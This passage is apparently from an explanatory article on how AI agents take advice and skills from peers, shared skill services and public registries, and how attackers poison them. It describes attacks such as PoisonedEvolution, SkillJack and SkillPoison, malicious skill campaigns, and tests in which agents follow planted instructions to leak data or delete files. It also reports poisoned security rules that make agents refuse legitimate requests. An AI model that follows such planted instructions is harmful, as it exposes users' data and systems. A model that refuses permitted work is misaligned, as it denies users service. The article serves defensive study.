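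Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the same limit, with the constant rounded to 2.4. If B has eight advisers and the best of them gets five rows in a thousand wrong, B will get at most 19 wrong, even if the other seven conspire against it. With 1,024 advisers, the limit rises only to 36. The proof doesn't depend on how the questions or bad answers arise, so a saboteur can't push the number of mistakes above the limit by waiting before it gives bad advice.

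Weights in this method never go back up, which is a drawback if the best adviser changes, for instance because a software update makes one teacher's experience obsolete. Littlestone and Warmuth also analyse a version in which no weight falls below a floor. The floor lets an adviser regain influence, but it also keeps a saboteur in the pool. Each time the best adviser changes, the learner makes further mistakes, in proportion to $\log N$.

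B can rely on this guarantee only if several conditions hold, and in a compromised setting each of them may fail.

The method relies on the answers reported as correct being true, though a few false ones do limited damage. If an adversary falsifies $f$ of them, the best adviser appears to make at most $m+f$ mistakes, and the learner makes at most $2.41(m+f+\log_2 N)+f$ real mistakes. Each false answer therefore raises the limit by about 3.4 mistakes. But if the adversary controls most of the feedback, the adviser that appears best is the one that agrees with the adversary, and the method will steer the learner towards it.

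The feedback must also cover advice that the learner rejected. Once B knows whether a row was a duplicate, it can mark all eight advisers right or wrong. An agent in the grid sees only where its own step took it, not where the other suggestions would have led. The limit does not carry over directly to the grid, which is why Derstroff and colleagues need a rule that keeps trying different peers.

Each mistake must be reversible and do limited harm, because the proof counts all mistakes equally. With eight advisers, one of them perfect, the formula still allows seven mistakes. B can correct seven wrongly flagged rows, but it can't recover the year's accounts if one mistake overwrites the only copy, and a saboteur would choose that mistake. B can partly meet this requirement by working on copies and taking advice only on steps it can undo.

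Finally, at least one adviser must be good. If the best of eight is wrong about 400 rows in a thousand, the limit is 971 mistakes, which is too high to protect B. If A is the only adviser, the method just follows A. B can improve on this by adding its own judgement to the pool, as the agents in *Peer Learning* add their own action to the suggestions. With two advisers, A and itself, B makes at most $2.41(m+1)$ mistakes, where $m$ is the smaller of the two error counts. So however bad A is, B makes at most about two and a half times as many mistakes as it would have made alone, plus two or three.

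### When advisers make the learner worse

Negative transfer occurs when a learner does worse with advice than without it. In *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016) worked out when this happens with several teachers. Their learner takes a majority vote of the teachers' recommended actions. It sometimes follows the vote and sometimes follows a policy it is learning for itself, and it relies on the teachers less over time.

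They measure performance by regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Let $\rho$ be the teachers' regret divided by the regret of the same learner without advice, and let $\beta$ be the weight the learner gives the teachers. The upper limit on the learner's regret is then the limit for learning alone, multiplied by

$$1-\beta+\rho\beta$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, perfect teachers ($\rho = 0$) halve the limit, and teachers with three times the learner's own regret double it. The effect depends on how good the teachers are compared with this learner, so even a strong teacher can hold back a learner that would have done better alone.

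Zhan and colleagues tested this on three small tasks with ten teachers that were optimal, chose actions at random, or recommended the action with the lowest value. With optimal teachers, the learner performed perfectly from the start. With random or worst-possible teachers, it did worse than without advice but eventually reached optimal behaviour. A rival method, which only chooses among the teachers' policies, learned nothing when the teachers were very poor.

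This suggests that a learner with uncorrupted rewards can recover from bad teachers' advice if it keeps learning for itself and follows a schedule for relying on them less. The loss comes early, while the learner still depends on them. B cannot easily avoid that loss by working out $\rho$ in advance because, as Zhan and colleagues point out, evaluating a teacher's policy on the new task amounts to trying it there.

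### Advice that depends on the next piece of advice

Results can also mislead a learner about an honest, competent teacher. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long corridor or a narrow bridge, and a teacher that knows the bridge well advises the robot to step onto it. This is the best action if the robot then moves as the teacher would. But if the teacher gives its next tip four steps later, the robot may have fallen off by then.

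According to Fachantidis and colleagues, the main difficulty in producing advice is that the value $Q(s,a)$ a teacher consults is correct only if the learner follows the teacher's policy from then on. In their Pac-Man experiments, teachers gave one tip every four steps, up to 1,000 tips, and students made their own decisions in between. The teacher that scored highest when playing alone (3,634 points on average) was not the best teacher. The lowest scorer (2,493) had learned to value actions by average reward over the long run, and its advice improved all five kinds of student. One of the other teachers significantly harmed a student that had the same learning settings as itself.

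The score $\omega$ in *Peer Learning* helps a learner judge whether to take a tip again, but a low score is not evidence that the teacher is hostile. The score estimates future reward under the learner's own policy, so a learner that keeps falling off the bridge will lower the tip's score even if the teacher is honest. To find out whether A is dishonest, B needs to try a whole sequence of A's advice, which exposes B to more harm if A is dishonest.

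A teacher can also send the reasons for its advice. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the teacher turns its policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on features of the situation that ends in an action. With each tip, it sends the tests that led to it. The learner rejects the tip before acting on it if the tests mention a feature that its own environment lacks, or if its own state contains a feature that the teacher's environment lacked. In a simulated rescue task, this improved transfer from a teacher trained without one of the features. But the check assumes that the teacher sends its real reasons, and a malicious teacher can invent reasons that mention only familiar features.

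### A hostile teacher with true examples

Zhang and colleagues' attacker chose which genuine trajectories a learner would see. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested a milder version of this attack on learners that fit a model to labelled examples. In each round, the teacher receives a random batch of 20 correctly labelled examples and passes one to the learner unaltered. A helpful teacher picks the example that should bring the learner's parameters closest to the right values, while the adversarial teacher picks the least helpful one.

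An ordinary learner updates only on the example the teacher chooses, and it barely improved with this adversarial teacher. A "teacher-aware" learner also compares that example with those the teacher passed over, and adjusts its parameters towards values that would explain the choice. When it knew that the teacher was choosing unhelpful examples, it reversed the direction of this adjustment and still learned effectively.

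This is encouraging, but the learner had several advantages. All the labels were true, it could see at least some of the rejected examples, and the experimenters had told it that the teacher was hostile. The adversary also chose its examples as though facing an ordinary learner. A wrong assumption about the teacher removes the benefit. In a separate experiment, a learner that expected a helpful teacher gained nothing from one that chose examples at random. B does not know which kind of teacher A is, and if A sends only selected records, B may not see the rest.

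### Language-model agents that keep a record

These experiments gave the learner a reward or a correct label at every step. B rarely gets either, and most recent work on language-model agents uses a record of past answers instead. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models a question, answers from other agents ("peers"), and those peers' answers to five earlier questions.

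They first trained small models with two peers, one of which had always been right and the other always wrong. To test whether the models used these records, they then switched the roles, so that the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, so the models were judging the current answers and largely ignoring the records. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems dropped from 73.0% to 5.4%, although it could solve 51.4% alone before training.

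The remedy has two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers and its profiles. In the adversarial test, one of four peers was always right, and the other three gave arguments with small errors that led to a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% alone on a set of general-knowledge questions, 84.4% with the peers' answers but no history, and 97.8% with the answers and its profiles. The test sets were small (90 questions in this test and 40 in the other), and a peer that is never wrong is easier to recognise as reliable than most real teachers would be.

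Zhou and colleagues also repeated the switch with models that used profiles. When the reliable peer began giving wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The model was now using the peer's record, as intended, which made it vulnerable to a peer that builds a good record and then exploits it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave changes in reliability to future research.

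Even an accurate record may not change what an agent does. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly negotiated with one another and rated their counterparts after each game. Their ratings were accurate, but without guidance on how to use them, the agents did not do significantly better than agents that kept no ratings.

In other systems, ordinary software keeps the record and updates it by a fixed rule. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each agent in a team a score between 0 and 1, learned over earlier questions, and divides the reward for each answer according to each agent's contribution. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) does not need a long record because it judges messages from a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each part of a text.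 With agents running on GPT-4o, it detected over 79% of malicious messages for every type of attack tested, and it remained effective when three of four agents were compromised. Such a method could in principle catch a trusted peer as soon as it becomes malicious, but only if the harmful message looks different from an honest one.

*SGTO-MAS* (2026) keeps a running average like the one in *Peer Learning*, but scores each agent on whether it followed the rules, respected the limits on its tools and avoided unsafe disclosures, minus a penalty for risk. This could count the stolen copy of B's spreadsheet against A even though the cleaning went well, but only if something on B's side detects the copy being sent out. The system also lowers its trust scores for agents with few recorded interactions. If A sends B one skill and the two never deal with each other again, A's score stays lowered, and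 B has to judge the skill by other means.

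## Turning shared experience into written skills

Keeping a record of A's advice is of little use to B when a lesson comes from many agents. Suppose A, B and the agents of thirty other firms send records of their work to a shared service, where a language model reads them and writes one spreadsheet skill for everybody. B then receives a rule about duplicate orders that no firm wrote, and it can't tell whose records the rule came from. The service also decides which of the agents' actions are worth teaching, so an attacker who can influence that decision can change the skill without having direct access to it.

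### From sessions to a skill

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a service of this kind, built at Alibaba. It runs in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, the users' agents work as usual, and software uploads a record of each session. The record contains the request, the agent's actions, the results and error messages, the user's replies and the final answer.
2. The service groups the sessions by the skill they used. Sessions that used no skill form a group of their own.
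3. A language model called the evolver compares the successful and failed sessions in each group. It then refines the skill, creates a new one for a procedure that keeps recurring, or skips the group because the evidence is too weak.
4. At night, the service runs the old and new versions of the skill on tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better.
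5. The next day, every agent works with the updated collection.

Pooling helps because different users try the same skill under different conditions. From A's records alone, the evolver might never learn that some firms split their shipments. If the duplicate rule works at A's firm and fails at B's, the evolver can compare the two and find the condition the rule is missing. It keeps the parts of a skill that successful sessions support and uses failed sessions to decide what to correct.

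Ma and colleagues tried this with eight simulated users over six days, using only one model, Qwen3-Max. Scores in the four reported task categories rose by 6 to 12 points. The score on search tasks, for example, rose from 22.7% to 34.6%.

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed batch of trajectories instead of a daily stream. An agent attempts a set of tasks with known answers, and software marks each trajectory as a success or a failure. A separate copy of the model, called an analyst, then reads each trajectory independently of the others and proposes an edit to the skill. Analysts of successes read the record once and pick out habits worth repeating. Analysts of failures can open the files, compare them with the correct answer and test a possible fix. They drop any failure they can't explain.

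The model then merges the edits in groups and repeats this on the results until one edit is left. With $n$ edits and groups of $b$, this takes $\lceil \log_b n \rceil$ rounds, so 200 edits in groups of eight would take three. Under its merging instructions, the model should prefer edits that recur across trajectories and discard one-off ones.

The gains can be large. On held-out spreadsheet tasks, the bigger of two Qwen models solved 27.7% without a skill, 48.3% with Anthropic's spreadsheet skill and 69.8% after Trace2Skill revised that skill. The smaller model solved 19.0% without a skill, only 9.7% with Anthropic's skill and 30.8% with the version the bigger model had revised.

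Both systems treat repetition as evidence, which is sensible when users are honest, because one firm's odd habit seldom appears in another firm's records. But repetition is only good evidence if the records are independent, and nothing stops one user from sending three records.

### Three hostile records in thirty

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with an attack called PoisonedEvolution. The attacker is an ordinary contributor who can read the current skill and submit a limited number of records, but cannot see other users' records or the evolver's instructions, and cannot edit any skill.

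The attack has to meet three conditions. Hostile records must get past any filter and reach the evolver (inclusion). The evolver must attribute the outcome to the harmful behaviour and select that behaviour as worth teaching (attribution). Finally, the behaviour must remain in the finished skill after summarizing and merging (realization).

Each trial used 30 records of spreadsheet work, 3 of them hostile. Chen and colleagues tried four harmful behaviours, with harmless stand-ins for the real targets. The table shows how many trials ended with each behaviour in the skill.

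| Behaviour | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sending confidential data out | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Deleting the source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Fetching software from the attacker's source | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Switching off security checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| All four | 546 of 600 | 369 of 600 |

The last behaviour shows that an attack's success depends heavily on how a system interprets its records. In the Trace2Skill trials, the hostile records were failed attempts, and the analyst looked for something missing that would explain the failure. A missing preparation step can plausibly explain a failure, but a security check left on rarely can. In SkillClaw, turning off the check could look like a normal part of the workflow. The choice of model also mattered. The attack worked in 70 of 100 trials with GPT-5.4 as SkillClaw's evolver, and in all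 100 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of hostile records in SkillClaw:

| Hostile records | All records | Share | Trials in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |

Three records in 100 got the harmful behaviour into the skill more than four times as often as one in 30, although the shares are nearly the same. Whether the behaviour recurs apparently matters most, so a large pool doesn't give B much protection. The behaviour reached the skill in all 25 trials when the records presented it as the reason for the outcome, but in only 8 of 25 when they merely contained it at one point.

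These numbers cover the skills the evolver writes, and SkillClaw might not distribute all of them. In the main tests, Chen and colleagues switched off two optional quality checks. One scores sessions, and the other tests a new skill before publication. The second is apparently the nightly comparison that Ma and colleagues rely on. Neither check uses the sender's identity, but either might have stopped some of the poisoned skills. Chen and colleagues also measured only the text of the skills. No agent carried out the harmful steps, and an agent that loaded such a skill might refuse to follow it or lack the permissions to do so.

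### Why inspecting the finished skill is harder

A service could have a model review each skill for harmful steps. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that such a review works much better on trajectories than on the skills extracted from them. They wrote 65 trajectories in which a harmful action served an innocent-sounding purpose, such as making a backup, and gave them to SkillX, another skill-extraction system. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the trajectories but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX extracted.

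The two percentages count different things, which exaggerates the drop. SkillX used a trajectory about backing up a music library to write one skill for retrieving the songs and another for emailing the details to a "backup" address. The first skill is harmless by itself. SkillX wrote about four skills per trajectory, and if only one in four contained the harmful action, even a perfect judge would have flagged only about 25% of the skills.

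Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation, though. A second system, Anything2Skill, produced 30 skills from 27 of the same trajectories, about one each, and the judge's flagging rate still fell from 100% to 44.4%. When Ying and colleagues showed the judge samples of SkillX's skills, it flagged 36.7% from the content alone and 10.0% when it also saw the name and description. Extraction gives a harmful action a tidy new name and description, which heavily influence the judge's verdict.

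Extraction can also filter out crude attacks. In the same mode, Anything2Skill produced no skills from 65 matching trajectories that described the actions in openly malicious language.

The attack also kept working after its source was deleted. Ying and colleagues ran 25 tasks under three conditions. The attack succeeded on 17 tasks when the poisoned trajectory was in the agent's context, on 10 when the agent instead chose from the extracted skills, and on 8 when it chose from those skills after the source trajectories had been deleted. They report this as 80% of skill-mediated attacks surviving deletion, a figure that rests on ten cases. The result is hardly surprising, since the skills are stored separately from the trajectories, and the two lost cases may be variation between runs.

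The success figures need more caution. Ying and colleagues used a single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, to extract, select and judge the skills. They counted an attack as successful if the model judged the agent's selected skill to be harmful or if the skill matched a list of suspicious text patterns. They didn't observe live harm. A skill that passed both checks couldn't count as a success, so the evidence that the attack is stealthy and the evidence that it works come largely from different skills.

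In a larger test on SkillX, the attack succeeded by this measure on 56.2% of 32 tasks. But 305 of the library's 356 skills were poisoned, far more than someone who contributes a few records could expect to poison. The closest evidence of how agents behaved is the code they wrote for four poisoned tasks, which contained a dangerous call in three.

### Poisoning with verified successes

PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack need records that contain a harmful action, which a careful reviewer could find. SkillPoison, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, works without such records. The attacker selects and annotates records of tasks the agent really solved, so every record passes verification. The harm comes from the resulting skills being too broad.

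In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Comparing their words is a good shortcut for many pairs, but it fails for "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris", which contain the same words. The researchers gave Trace2Skill 15 selected records of successes in which the shortcut had worked, with notes that credited it for the result. Accuracy with the resulting skill was 3.8%, against 78.6% with a skill from 15 ordinary successes. With five such selected records it was 64.3%, and with ten it was 21.9%.

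The effect was smaller elsewhere. AutoSkill, a system that builds skills from dialogues, fell from 80.0% to 57.6% on the same sentences. On a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 44.1% with AutoSkill and to 36.0% with Trace2Skill.

The attacker had a strong position in these tests because each skill came entirely from records the attacker had selected, whereas PoisonedEvolution needed only three such records in thirty. A third test set, on whether one sentence follows from another, also consisted of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy there fell from 92% to 13% with Trace2Skill. This drop measures how badly the skill does where it shouldn't apply, not how often a firm's own work would include such cases.

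*OEP* uses similar material but, according to Noor and Jiang, targets the step in which an agent reflects on its own work. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to skill extraction and measured the share of correct answers that turned into the intended kind of error. Across six combinations of task and system, that share ranged from 0% to 20.5% for OEP and from 17.9% to 95.7% for SkillPoison. Their version of OEP left out SkillPoison's selection method and notes, so the gap is better evidence of the value of those additions than of how well OEP works against the agents it was designed for.

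### Why the attack papers disagree

Zhang and colleagues also ran the two earlier attacks, and their results don't match those in the original papers. They tried each attack nine times on each of two systems, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. The complete target behaviour reached the skill in only 3 of the 36 attempts, all using SkillJack on Trace2Skill. In 24 attempts the system rejected the material as unsafe, and in 9 it kept only part of the behaviour.

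The results conflict most for PoisonedEvolution on Trace2Skill, where all nine attempts ended in rejection. Chen and colleagues report a 61.5% success rate on the same system. At that rate, nine failures in a row would happen about one time in 5,000, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

The choice of harmful behaviour may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of only 18.7% on Trace2Skill for switching off security checks. At that rate, nine attempts would all fail about 16% of the time.

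The two groups also counted successes differently. Zhang and colleagues required the complete behaviour, while Chen and colleagues counted new text that expressed the harmful action together with its target or setting. A looser count might turn some of the nine partial results into successes, but it can't explain the 24 rejections.

The studies also used different models and systems. Unless they stated otherwise, Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not among the six evolvers in Chen and colleagues' main test. Ying and colleagues did use that model, but they tested SkillJack on SkillX and Anything2Skill, so the two SkillJack results come from different systems. Zhang and colleagues may also have reproduced the rival attacks less effectively than their inventors would have.

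The most useful evidence comes from another part of Zhang and colleagues' paper, where they gave both earlier attacks a harmless-looking target, the habit of comparing words. On Trace2Skill, PoisonedEvolution turned 93.6% of the correct answers about sentence pairs into the intended error, and SkillJack turned 84.4%. These were again Zhang and colleagues' versions of the attacks, so poor reproduction is unlikely to be the main reason for the rejections. More likely, the model recognised an openly harmful action and refused to write it down.

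This explanation fits both sets of results reasonably well, but not fully. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and on AutoSkill the same attacks reached only 13.4% and 12.4% with the new target. A model's tendency to avoid writing harmful instructions is a defence, but its strength varies with the model, the system and the behaviour. It offers little protection against a behaviour that is correct in the records but wrong elsewhere.

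### Security rules as a target

The same problem affects systems that extract security rules instead of working methods. Noor and Jiang measured how much one overly broad rule harmed the office agent that SED protects. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After SED learned from a single poisoned episode, the agent completed 18 (36%). In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. More poisoned episodes didn't broaden the rule further.

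Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all failed. For example, they put false reports of harm into the output of the agent's tools. These reports did not fool SED's judge in any of the ten cases, because the judge looked at what the agent had actually done. The weak point was the later step of writing the rule.

They tested two ways to narrow the rules. The first, borrowed from a defence called Membrane, gives the model that writes the rule both the attack and a similar but legitimate request. The second tests each draft rule on eight invented legitimate requests and sends it back for rewriting if it is too broad. The table shows the share of legitimate requests that two protected agents completed.

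| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With a test of each draft rule | 88% | 60% |
| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies preserved the protection against the original attack, but neither restored full service. Noor and Jiang report a similar pattern in Membrane's own results. When an attacker had poisoned 20% of Membrane's memory, the success rate of attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

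### Do skill libraries clean themselves?

Ma and colleagues give a reason to be less worried. Since SkillClaw accepts a new version only if it does better than the old one, they argue, the collection that agents use "does not degrade over time". The more general argument is that a library will sooner or later retire any skill that fails:

1. A bad skill makes tasks fail.
2. The failures occur among the tasks that the system checks.
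3. The system recognises them as failures and connects them with the skill.
4. The system then repairs or retires the skill, and this ends the harm.
5. So bad skills do not last.

This argument works well for lessons that are simply false. For example, a test on dollar invoices will expose the rule that text amounts are always in euros. The check in SkillClaw was also fairly strict. Over the six days, the service proposed new skill text 19 times and accepted it 6 times.

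PoisonedEvolution challenges the premise that a bad skill makes tasks fail, since a leak need not spoil the spreadsheet. Let $U(s)$ be the success rate with skill $s$, and let $H(s)$ be harm that the success rate doesn't reflect, on the same scale. The nightly test accepts a new version $s'$ if

$$U(s') > U(s), \quad\text{but users need}\quad U(s')-H(s') > U(s)-H(s).$$

The 27 honest records in a batch of 30 may improve the skill enough for it to pass the nightly test even with the harmful line included. Results from Chen and colleagues slightly support this. Their agent solved 20 of 100 spreadsheet tasks with a poisoned skill and 18 with no skill. But a difference of two tasks is very small, and they did not compare the poisoned skill with the current one, as the nightly test would.

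SkillClaw's evolver may preserve a harmful step once it is in the skill, because it keeps what successful sessions support. A leak that occurs in every successful session can therefore look like part of the method. Agents that follow the skill would then produce more successful sessions with the leak, creating a feedback loop that Chen and colleagues describe but did not measure.

SkillPoison's skills fail very visibly, but the paper challenges the assumption that they will fail on the tasks the system checks. The selected records contain only contexts in which the behaviour works, so a test on similar tasks would find nothing wrong. The same is true of OEP's material.

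How long such a skill would last depends on the tasks users bring next. If they often bring sentence pairs with the same words in a different order, a nightly test on the day's tasks should quickly expose a skill that gets 3.8% of those pairs right. A behaviour that goes wrong only in situations that are rare in ordinary work could last much longer. Zhang and colleagues formed each skill once and then tested it, so their results don't show whether a library in continuous use would recover.

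The poisoned security rules cause failures on ordinary requests. The user notices these failures at once, but SED doesn't recognize them because its judge checks for harmful actions, and refusing to add a new employee doesn't count as one. The agent's success rate recovered to about 60–65% as later harmless requests accumulated, but Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete the poisoned rule. Their test of draft rules works better because it counts refusing a legitimate request as an error.

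SkillJack bears on the last premise, that the repair ends the harm. Deleting only the bad records does not stop the attack, because the skills remain. Removing the skill itself from the library would stop it, if somebody could identify the right one, which the innocent labels make harder.

The argument also depends on the nightly test being accurate, and SkillClaw's own results give reason to doubt that it is. In the safety category, the score stayed at 24% for four days, then rose to 32% after a night when the service reran the same skills without adding any new text. In the search category, 4.6 points of the 11.8-point gain arose in the same way. If scores can move this much without any change to the skills, a new version can win the test by luck.

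Suppose a slightly worse version has a 30% chance of winning one comparison, and an attacker gets one such version proposed each night. The chance that at least one passes within six nights is

$$1-0.7^6 \approx 0.88.$$

The quality of the skills can fall even though the best score the service has measured never does. Ma and colleagues could reduce this risk by repeating each comparison, though this would take more computing. Repetition would not help against a skill that leaks data, because the leak doesn't change the score.

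## Skills taken from public registries

Instead of joining a shared service, B's firm can install a finished spreadsheet skill from a registry, a public site where agents or their users get skills. The firm sees the skill's name, description and files, the publisher's account name, and often the number of earlier installs. It doesn't see the trajectories behind the rules or the failed attempts, and it usually can't tell whether a person or an agent worked out the rules. A copy of a good skill with one harmful line added looks much the same as the original.

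An agent that learns a skill from a public registry does not know the teacher, and the registry may not either. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026. Both registries find their listings mainly by crawling public code repositories, and neither vets them.

### How a skill differs from a package or a web page

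Programmers have for years installed strangers' code from package registries such as npm and PyPI, where attackers have put malicious packages. A skill can do the same kind of damage, because its scripts run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. An agent also treats the text of a skill as instructions, which npm doesn't do with a package's documentation. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, 532 of 632 harmful elements were in SKILL.md, and only 8.5% were in executable code. An attacker therefore needs little technical knowledge, and a scanner that checks only code will miss most of these elements.

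An agent also reads strangers' text when it opens a web page, but it should treat the page as information. Planting instructions in such text is called prompt injection. Many defences separate instructions from data, so that the agent obeys its user and only reads the page. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out that this separation doesn't work for skills, because the agent should follow nearly everything in them. In one example, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to back up every edited file to a server, which is sensible only if B's firm trusts whoever runs that server.

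### Two campaigns

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands and change files. Its users get skills from a registry called ClawHub. *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the skills often looked clean but contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program from somewhere else. More than 300 of them came from a single account. ClawHub later agreed to have VirusTotal check its skills, so VirusTotal is not a disinterested source.

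TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes findings by Zenity Labs about a second campaign, on the registry skills.sh. Zenity Labs is part of a company that sells security products for AI agents. Attackers copied existing skills, published the copies, waited for people to install them and then added code that steals credentials. Anyone who inspected a copy before the change would have found nothing wrong with it. The waiting saboteur uses the same strategy, but builds up a trust score instead of an install count.

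One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs across all its copies. This total doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person or automated system can install a skill many times, and some installs took place before the attackers changed the code. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft have removed the malicious skills, but users still have to delete the copies on their own machines.

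### How many skills are malicious

Liu and colleagues made the most careful count. Two other counts come from companies that sell security products. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) work at Snyk, and their report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, recommends Snyk's own scanner. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) summarises a count by the antivirus company ESET.

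| Count | Sample | What counts | How confirmed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two registries, January 2026 | Deliberate harm, such as stealing passwords or manipulating the agent | Behaviour in a sealed test environment, then agreement of two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, confirmed | 3,984 skills ever listed on ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | Malware, data theft and similar attacks | Manual review of some of the skills that the scanner flagged | 76 (1.9%) |
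| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, flagged | The same 3,984 | At least one "critical" warning | Scanner only | 534 (13.4%) |
| ESET, in Help Net Security | Nearly 900,000 skills, by May 2026 | "Malicious", without a definition | Not explained | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |

The share that Snyk confirmed is twelve times the share in the academic study. One reason is that Snyk scanned ClawHub during the campaign there, while Liu and colleagues looked at other registries earlier.

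The number of skills counted as malicious also depends heavily on whether suspicious ones are confirmed. Liu and colleagues searched all the skills for 14 suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds at a time in an environment baited with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157. The registries removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of being notified, which suggests that few were false alarms.

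This procedure misses attacks that take longer to appear. When Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the test run had not activated. If the 1.9% rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the share of malicious skills would rise from 0.16% to about 0.24%. If every dormant trigger also hid an attack, the share would exceed 4%. Liu and colleagues don't claim that, and some of the dormant code may just be unfinished. But backdoors are designed to stay dormant, so a one-minute run can't distinguish them from unfinished code.

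Snyk's count of 76 is also a minimum, because its staff didn't have time to review every skill the scanner had flagged. The 300 or more skills from one ClawHub account would alone make up over 7% of the 3,984, if Snyk's snapshot included them all. The 13.4% may be too high, because nobody checked most of the flagged skills. Snyk also reports that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch third-party content, such as web pages or forum posts. An attacker could plant instructions in that content, but many of these skills are harmless in themselves.

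The percentage of skills found to be malicious depends heavily on what else is in the sample. In March 2026, ESET had scanned about 60,000 skills and called about 600 of them malicious, or 1%. By May, the number of malicious skills had grown fivefold, but their share had fallen to about 0.3% because ESET had scanned fifteen times as many skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. The skills that people or registries submit for scanning may differ from those in a full crawl of a registry, so a percentage from this sample would not be directly comparable with the others. If some skills hide their instructions from reviewers, counts that rely on reading the skills will be too low.

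One attacker can publish many malicious skills, so these figures don't show how many attackers there are. Liu and colleagues traced 85 of their 157 malicious skills to one actor, who published near-identical skills under the names of 85 brands. Snyk found one party with more than 40 similar skills, and Snyk counted a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name. A few attackers can therefore account for most of the malicious skills, and the totals can jump when one of them automates its uploads.

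For B, the difference between the two confirmed shares is large. If B installs $n$ skills at random from a registry where a share $p$ is malicious, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If agent B installed 20 skills chosen at random, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 3% if 0.16% of all the skills were malicious, and about 32% if 1.9% were. In practice, B would not choose at random. Using only publishers it knows would lower the risk, but attackers imitate the names that B is likely to search for.

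### How often agents follow a poisoned skill

Installing a poisoned skill does harm only if the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues poisoned skills but did not establish whether agents would act on them. Two sets of tests from 2026 suggest that many would.

Schmotz and colleagues, one of whom also works at Snyk, added harmful instructions to 23 skills for jobs such as document processing, payments and healthcare. Some instructions were subtle, like the backup to an outside server. When they had no rule to go by, the agents carried out 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of these. Others were plainly destructive, such as deleting the whole file system, and the agents carried out 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of them. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the destructive instructions, so small differences between models mean little.

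When Schmotz and colleagues moved the harmful step of a subtle attack from the skill's text into a script, the attack's success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8%. Agents often ran the script without reading it.

They also tested whether a rule from the user's firm would help. For each subtle instruction, they wrote one rule that allowed the action and one that forbade it. A perfect agent would always act under the first rule and never under the second. Averaged over three models, the agents acted in 46.8% of cases without a rule, 43.1% when a rule allowed the action and 26.1% when a rule forbade it. Because even permission made the agents slightly less likely to act, they seem to have become more cautious whenever a rule mentioned the action, without properly applying the rule.

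*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with newer models, using 879 attacks on 71 skills, mostly for coding and data processing. In 687 of the attacks, the poisoned skill does its damage during the task for which the agent loads it. In the other 192, the first task goes normally but silently changes the stored skill, and the damage comes when the agent uses the skill again. Software checked whether the harm had occurred, for example whether private data had left the test environment. The table shows the results in percent.

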